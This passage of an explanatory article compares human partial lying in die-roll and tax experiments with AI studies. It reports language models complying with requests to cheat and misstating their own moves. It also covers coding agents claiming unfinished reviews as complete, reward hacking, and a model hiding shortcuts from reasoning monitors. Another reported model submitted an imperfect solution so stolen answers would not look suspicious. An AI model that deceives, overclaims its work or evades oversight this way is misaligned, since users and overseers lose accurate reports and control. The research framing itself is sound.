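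Human agents and GPT-4 each followed more than 96% of the requests for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, which meant reporting ten 6s, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. Most of the humans who did not comply reported the rolls honestly.

Human agents still often refused to cheat when given instructions written for a chatbot, and GPT-4 still complied with instructions written for a person, so the difference between them did not depend on subtleties of wording.

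The results for partial cheating are less clear. About half of the human agents refused these requests too, and GPT-4's reports were slightly more dishonest than theirs. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, told Scientific American that the AI sometimes struggled with nuance in instructions to cheat partially. Human readers also disagreed about what these instructions meant, so when a report didn't match the request, the reason may be that the request was unclear rather than that the agent failed to follow it.

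### Newer models and added prohibitions

Köbis and colleagues later gave 55 requests for full cheating to four models: GPT-4 (June 2023 version), GPT-4o (May 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and Llama 3.3 (accessed in December 2024). Llama complied with 79% of the requests, and the other three models each complied with 98%.

These rates are for models from 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with models released in 2026, so the experiment doesn't show how often current models would comply.

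The researchers also tested whether a warning would stop the cheating. They wrote three messages:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity
- a specific reminder that reporting a die roll inaccurately is dishonest
- a prohibition on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances.

Each message appeared either in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4 mostly reported honestly with all six combinations of message and position. The three newer models still complied with most requests to cheat, except when the prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions.

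That combination reduced the odds of compliance by a factor of about 125, which would lower compliance from 93%, the average across the four models, to about 10%. But the messages in the user's instructions always came last, so their position may have mattered as much as who appeared to have written them. A model that gives most weight to the latest and most specific instruction would behave the same way.

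Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more strongly to please users. The comparison can't establish this, since the four models came from three companies and differed in many other ways.

The researchers' use of medians could also have made some results look like partial cheating. They gave each model every instruction four times and classified the median total. If a model reported honestly twice, with a total of 35 each time, and claimed ten 6s twice, with a total of 60 each time, the median would be 47.5. This would count as partial cheating even though none of the four reports was partly dishonest. The problem is probably small where 98% of the results were full cheating, but it could matter more where a warning made a model's behavior inconsistent.

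### The tax version

The fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar would keep 65 cents after declaring all of it, 82.5 cents after declaring half, and the whole dollar after declaring nothing. Cheating therefore took money from a charity that participants said they strongly supported.

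The final sample of 695 people again wrote instructions for a chatbot and for a human agent. On average they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

The table shows what the agents did with the resulting 1,390 instructions. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Request | Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
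|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | Human | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Be honest | Language model | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Cheat partly | Human | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Cheat partly | Language model | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Cheat fully | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Cheat fully | Language model | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Köbis and colleagues emphasize that human agents were much less likely than the language model to comply with requests for full cheating (26% against 61%). But human agents were no more likely to be completely honest, with 35% of both groups declaring everything. People often cheated only partially, while the language model almost always declared either everything or nothing.

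This is the study's clearest contrast between human partial cheating and a language model's behavior. The human agents could not have been trying to make their reports believable, because the researchers had given them the true income. Some may have felt that hiding half of someone's income was less bad than hiding all of it. The same feeling could also explain the partial lies in experiments where the experimenter could recover the draw.

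Some of the 39% may have other causes. Human agents declared only part of the income in 10% of cases even when the instructions asked for honesty, which suggests that some misunderstood the task. Their bonus also depended on choosing the correct income range out of six, not the exact amount. An agent told to declare nothing could therefore have declared a few cents, earned the bonus, and still appeared in the table as a partial cheater.

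When asked to cheat partly, the language model complied less than a third of the time and declared everything 61% of the time. It was more likely than people to declare nothing, but also slightly more likely to declare everything, so Rahwan's comment that models behaved more dishonestly than people after such requests is only half right for this version.

Adding a prohibition on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions also reduced the odds that models complied with requests for full cheating, by a factor of about 17. A specific reminder in the system prompt had no clear effect.

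### How the task differs from a private die roll

Researchers gave the language models the true rolls or the true income, so they could count every false report instead of estimating lying from a group's reports. But reputation models depend on uncertainty about whether a report is true. Because the researchers knew the true values, a smaller lie was no more believable than a bigger one.

A model that follows an instruction to cheat a little is not showing a preference for small lies, because the person who wrote the instruction chose how much to cheat and the model received no payment. If more people asked for partial cheating, a model that followed instructions well would cheat partially more often, even if the model had not changed. The proportions of honest reports, partial cheating and full cheating therefore depend largely on what people request.

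Human participants in a private task choose whether to lie and by how much. To compare models with them, researchers would need to give a model a reason to misreport and a range of possible lies, without asking it to lie. The match would be even closer if the model drew its own random number and reported it. None of the studies described below has a model do this, and none measures partial lies.

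### Models that misstate their own moves

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 language models without telling them to deceive anyone. Each model played a game against another player. The model chose option A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. Taylor and Bergen counted the message as a misstatement if it named the option the model had not chosen.

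The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A model that chose A could gain by persuading its opponent that it had chosen B. In other versions, Taylor and Bergen made a false message less useful or added a reminder that lying is morally wrong. They ran every version 144 times with each model.

| Change to the game | Models that misstated their move significantly less often |
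|---|---|
| All payoffs were zero | 11 of 18 |
| Both players could get their best result by cooperating | 4 of 18 |
| The other player had already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt said that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

Every model misstated its move in at least one version. After correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained clear in only four models. The effect of turn order is especially informative because turn order changed only the usefulness of the message, not the payoffs. If the false messages had been random errors, they should have been about as common after the other player had chosen.

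The highest rate of misstatement in Matching Pennies was about 50%, which is the rate expected when messages have no connection to moves. An opponent can learn nothing from such messages, so a skilled player would want to send them, but a model that picked its messages at random would reach the same rate. The rate therefore doesn't show that those models tried to mislead their opponent half of the time and were sincere otherwise.

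The game has only two options, like a coin flip, so a partial lie is impossible. The models also reported a move they had chosen rather than a random outcome they had received.

### Whether reasoning makes models more honest

Taylor and Bergen found that models trained to reason at length before answering misstated their moves more often. Qwen 3 30B Thinking misstated its moves much more often than the Instruct version of the same model, and Magistral Small did so more often than Mistral Small, the related model without this training. Models that scored higher on separate reasoning tests also tended to adjust their false messages more to the situation.

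*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports the opposite, that reasoning increases honesty, in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. *Think Before You Lie* used moral dilemmas, where thinking for longer may bring up reasons to be honest, while in Matching Pennies it may lead a model to notice that a false message could help it win. Taylor and Bergen also compared models with different training, so something other than reasoning could have caused their result. *Think Before You Lie* classifies responses as either honest or deceptive, so it too cannot identify partial lies.

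### Broken announcements

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models act as they have announced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) compared what nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, announced publicly with their later moves, and found that they easily broke their promises for their own benefit. Another language model read the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and scored it on a five-point scale, from no mention of the announcement to strategic reasoning, such as noting that nobody could observe the move.

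The scale measures how explicitly a model's reasoning acknowledges the broken promise, not how far its move departed from that promise. A broken announcement isn't necessarily a false report, because the model may decide on a different move after making the announcement. Taylor and Bergen avoided this ambiguity in their main game by having the model choose its move before writing the message.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, placed models in a game where players compete for resources, attack each other and draw on a shared environment. The models could declare their planned attacks, and some declarations were false even when the instructions did not permit lying. Explicit permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct betrayal. The comparison distinguishes kinds of lie but doesn't show whether any lie was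 smaller than the one that would have benefited the model most.

### An exaggeration that looks like a partial lie

Of these studies, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a graded lie. The researchers told eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a true value between 0 and 1. The model sent a message to a receiver, who would then choose a number. The receiver wanted to choose the true value, but the model's stated payoff was highest if the receiver chose a slightly larger number. The difference between these two numbers, called the bias, ranged from 0 to 0.12.

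Every model reported the true value when there was no bias, but with a positive bias the models typically reported the true value plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, although a third of the prompts stressed honest communication.

Suppose the true value is 0.40 and the bias is 0.12. A typical report would be 0.52, which is higher than the truth but far below the top of the scale. It looks like a partial lie, but the payoffs suggest otherwise. The model loses the square of the distance between the receiver's choice and 0.52. If the receiver believes every report, the results are:

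| Report | Loss to the model |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (the truth) | 0.0144 |
| 0.52 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.2304 |

Reporting 0.52 is therefore the most profitable lie available, like claiming a 5 in Zurich, so a model that reports it is lying fully rather than partially. If the receiver has learned to subtract the bias, the exaggeration gains nothing, because the receiver chooses 0.40, just as if the model had told the truth.

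The report may not be a lie. In the ordinary versions of the task, the models were told in the prompt that the receiver would choose a number after reading their message, and they mostly sent only a number. So a message of "0.52" could be a false statement about the true value or a recommendation about what to choose.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues could remove both ambiguities by asking explicitly for the true value and making the model's payoff rise with its report all the way to 1. A report of 0.52 would then be a partial lie that gives up some of the payoff.

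## AI outputs that comply only in part

An AI output partially complies when it meets part of what a request or rule demands and can pass as acceptable under the policy. A model might answer half of a risky question, or do most of a programming job and say it is finished. This can look like a participant rolling a 2 and reporting a 4, because the output stops short of an obvious violation. But developers may have designed the model to answer only in part, or the model may have made a mistake. It may also have learned in training to produce whatever looks good to a grader, which is the closest of these explanations to a person's wish to appear honest.

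### Partial answers by design

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a risky question in full or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that the company adopted for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out restricted details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. For example, if someone asks for car thieves' most effective methods, the policy permits only a broad overview of well-known methods, so a model that fully follows the policy gives the user only part of what they asked for.

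During training, each response receives a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Invented scores for the question about car thieves show why a partial answer can win:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
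| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A partial liar who claims 4 francs instead of 5 gives up a franc, but a model that gives the overview gives up no reward, because no other response is rewarded more.

The formula could also favor small violations. A borderline violation gets a safety score between 0 and 1, so an overview with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 for both safety and helpfulness. Multiplied together, these give 0.81, which is more than the fully compliant version earns. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for helpfulness within strict safety limits, but multiplying the two scores does not by itself enforce a strict limit.

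In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of responses as safe from a model with the new training, and 87% from a model trained to refuse. They found the response from the model with the new training more helpful in 53% of pairs, and the response from the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. The new training also seems to make violations milder. Among unsafe responses to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of those from the older o3. However, the models differ in more than their safety training.

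A shift from serious violations to mild ones resembles a shift from maximal to partial lies, but its likely cause is a penalty that grows with the severity of the violation. That penalty is more like a lying cost that grows with the size of the lie than like a fear of suspicion. A partial answer also often states what it leaves out, whereas a partial lie works only if the audience doesn't know that anything is wrong. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 tells the user that it can't give the technical details and then lists what it can do instead.

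### Mistakes and doubt

A model may also do only part of a task because it can't do the rest, or because it wrongly believes it has finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples from coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run programs on their own. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the changes never reached the pull request (the proposal to add them to the project). The agent had done nearly the whole job, and a careful human programmer could make the same mistake.

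Of the unfaithful claims in the study, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. The most common type, with 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In 71 claims, the agent promised that the program would handle a situation that it did not handle. In 56, the agent treated a limited check as proof that something worked, so it had some evidence for its claim but not enough.

Honest mistakes would also produce mostly overstatements, so the direction of these errors does not establish a motive. An agent that wrongly judges its work finished stops and reports success. Overly modest reports would be less common, because an agent that wrongly judges its work unfinished keeps going and may discover the mistake.

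A model may also give a partial answer because it is unsure. If a user asks for the dates of ten treaties, for example, the model might give seven and say that it isn't sure of the other three, which is partial compliance without concealment. Other models guess instead. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, links cheating on long coding tasks to overconfidence, such as confident answers about a command-line tool that does not exist. It suggests that a general tendency to bluff might cause both, but that the developer's priorities might also explain the link. If bluffing is the cause, some false reports that look calculated may involve no thought about an audience.

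### Rewarding what a grader can see

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If the grader reads only the final report, a false claim of success can score as well as a true one and better than an admission of failure.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have done work that they have not done. They gave 12 models tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full, and the instructions asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. The researchers then checked the agent's activity log to see which files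 it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. Another language model sorted the reports from these incomplete reviews:

| What the report said | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
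| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

An agent that skips some of the payment files and then says it has read them all is reporting partial work as complete. This is harder to excuse as a lack of ability than the misplaced upload, because the agent had access to the files and to a log of which ones it had opened, though it could still have lost track. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, so their counts include careless reports as well as any deliberate ones.

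How much of the material an agent had read seemed to make little difference to whether it claimed a complete review. Agents that had read less than a tenth made the claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If a false claim became harder for a model to make the further it was from the truth, the agents that had read least should have made it less often.

However, the categories don't distinguish partial lies from full ones. An agent that opened 20 of 40 files would probably get the same label whether it claimed to have read 30 or all 40.

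Each set of files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users had a warning.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have caused the overclaiming. Graders may have rewarded both finished work and convincing reports because they couldn't tell them apart. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so nothing in training taught them that the work mattered more than the claim. The second explanation requires only that the model repeat a habit on a harder task, not that it care about an audience. The experiment did not test either explanation.

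OpenAI has blamed earlier false claims by o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Three GPT-5.6 models released after this change still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, because nobody tested the same models without it. The training also used impossible tasks, whereas reviewing a long list of files is only tedious.

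Models also differ greatly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer ones since. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, on how often models exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of solving the task. The rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that rarely does this may still overstate its work, but the range is too wide to generalize about how AI models behave.

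### Whether models respond to an audience

Reputation models of human lying assume that people adjust their reports to what an audience will think. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a similar idea in versions of o3 saved at different points in its training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

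| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. The effect extended beyond honesty. On 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues used documents about trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. They found that as training went on, the versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers.

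This is the best evidence that a grader can act as an audience for a model. In the die-roll experiments, people who worry about an audience usually lie less or tell a more believable lie, because they assume the audience disapproves of lying. But a model that follows its grader will become more or less honest depending on what it believes the grader rewards.

The tested versions of o3 had not received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released. The task also didn't allow partial lies, because the only choices were to keep the promise or break it.

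Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, the grader's penalty for cheating by taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

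Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the increase in signs of shortcuts. It would have failed to mention 11 at the start and 46 at the end. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

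The change resembles reputation management in that pressure on the visible part of the behavior changed mainly that part. But training can produce the same change in a model that has no plan to conceal anything and no notion of being watched. If mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning lowers the model's score and taking the shortcut raises it, training will favor taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

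Asking a model afterwards doesn't settle what it was doing. The UK's AI Security Institute reads the records of its cybersecurity tests to check for cheating, which includes breaking the rules of a task to reach the goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their 475 runs each. When the institute asked the models about the cheating, they called their behavior wrong less than half the time. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that the models also often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

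One incident looks much more like a partial lie told to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task. It deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A person who rolls a 1 on an ordinary die and claims a 5 instead of a 6 might reason in the same way. The incident shows that a model can produce this reasoning, but one case can't establish how common it is, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acted.

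### If 60 of 100 software tests pass

An experiment could look for partial lies more directly. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and 60 of the program's 100 tests pass at the end. The evaluator has a separate record of this, and the instructions say that more passing tests earn a better score. If the agent knows the true number, a report of 60 is honest, 85 is a partial lie and 100 is a maximal lie.

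If an agent reports that 85 tests passed when only 60 did, that single report is weak evidence of deliberate misreporting, because the agent may have counted 25 skipped tests as passes. To check, the evaluator can show the same results to a fresh copy of the agent, present them as someone else's work, and ask how many tests passed. If the copy also answers 85, the agent probably can't read the results correctly. If it answers 60, inability probably doesn't explain the original report.

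The evaluator should then repeat the task many times in two versions. In one, the agent learns that the evaluator will see only its report. In the other, it learns that the evaluator will also see the test results. Here are some invented outcomes for 100 runs of each version:

| Explanation | Evaluator sees only the report | Evaluator also sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Random misreading | 70 report 60, 15 report less, 15 report more | About the same |
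| Skipped tests counted as passes | 100 report 85 | The same |
| Partial lying to be believed | 50 report 60, 40 report 85, 10 report 100 | 90 report 60, 10 report 100 |
| Maximal lying | 50 report 60, 50 report 100 | 90 report 60, 10 report 100 |

Errors should be about as common whether or not the evaluator can see the results, unless the agent takes more care when someone will check. A partial lie told to be believed should disappear when the evaluator can see the results, because 85 is then as plainly false as 100. Abeler and colleagues made the same comparison with people by making the draw recoverable. If the agent still reports 85 when the evaluator can see the results, but counts correctly when checking someone else's work, it is avoiding 100 for some reason other than believability.

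Changing the true number would show how the agent chooses the number it reports. If it reports 55 when 30 tests pass and 85 when 60 pass, it is adding a fixed amount to the truth, but if it reports 85 both times, it is choosing a number that sounds plausible. Researchers can rarely make this comparison with people, because people behave differently the second time they do a task. A fresh copy of an agent can repeat the task without remembering it.

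As with die rolls, the average can mislead. An agent that reports 60 in 37 runs and 100 in the other 63 averages about 85 without ever telling a partial lie. It takes about 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of 85s from 40% to 20%. With 20 runs, the number Smyth and colleagues used for each model and task, the share would have to fall almost to zero for the same chance of detection.

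The example also differs from a die roll in how suspicious the best result looks. Reporting the top number on a die is suspicious because only a sixth of people should roll it. In software, people expect a finished program to pass every test, so a report of 100 may raise fewer questions than a report of 85, which could lead someone to ask about the other 15. An agent that wants to be believed could therefore have a reason to tell the maximal lie. To reproduce the conditions of a die roll, the evaluator would need a task so hard that a perfect result is rare, and the agent would have to know that it is rare.

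### What a grader's reward can and cannot stand for

Suppose that the experiment does find partial lies, and that they disappear when the evaluator can see the results. This would match the behavior of people who want to seem truthful, but a simple calculation of reward could produce the same pattern. Let the agent earn one point for each test it reports as passing, provided that the grader accepts the report, and nothing otherwise. With invented chances of acceptance, the expected rewards are:

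| Report | Chance that the grader accepts it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 85 | 90% | 76.5 |
| 100 | 70% | 70 |

An agent that cares only about reward will report 85. If the grader can see the test results and rejects every false report, the same agent will report 60. The grader's doubts play the same role as suspicion in the human models. The agent in this example has no aversion to lying and no self-image to protect.

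The evidence that people are averse to lying comes from those who admit to a bad roll when nobody could have caught them lying. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an agent that reports 60 although it believes the grader will accept 100. This would show that the agent gives up reward to be honest, but not why, since earlier training may have rewarded honesty or the agent may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized a choice between grader and user as a test and picked the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

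Economists infer people's aversion to lying from their choices, but they also have other reasons to believe that lying makes many people uncomfortable. The same choices by a model show a stable tendency to avoid false statements, but not whether anything like discomfort accompanies it. Concern for self-image is even harder to infer from a model's choices. If an earlier round of testing had shown 85 passes and the agent reported that figure, it would look just like a person who reports a second die roll to ease their conscience, but it could equally have read the wrong line.

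The die-roll task also has a much clearer rule than most AI policies, because every report is either true or false. Under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, by contrast, reviewers must judge whether a response would make a harmful act meaningfully easier, which depends on how specific and practical the advice is. Reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether an overview of car theft complies fully or only in part, just as readers disagreed about which instructions were requests for partial cheating in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Researchers therefore have to settle what the rule requires before they can say that a model has followed only part of it.

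A die-roll participant has to enter a number, but an AI agent can leave information out of its report. In the file reviews, Grok-4.6 did not say whether the review was complete in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews, and explicitly claimed that it was in only eight. Claude Opus 5 always said whether the review was complete, but falsely claimed that it was in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Grok's pattern would fit an aversion to making false statements but not to leaving false impressions. It would also fit a tendency to write short reports.
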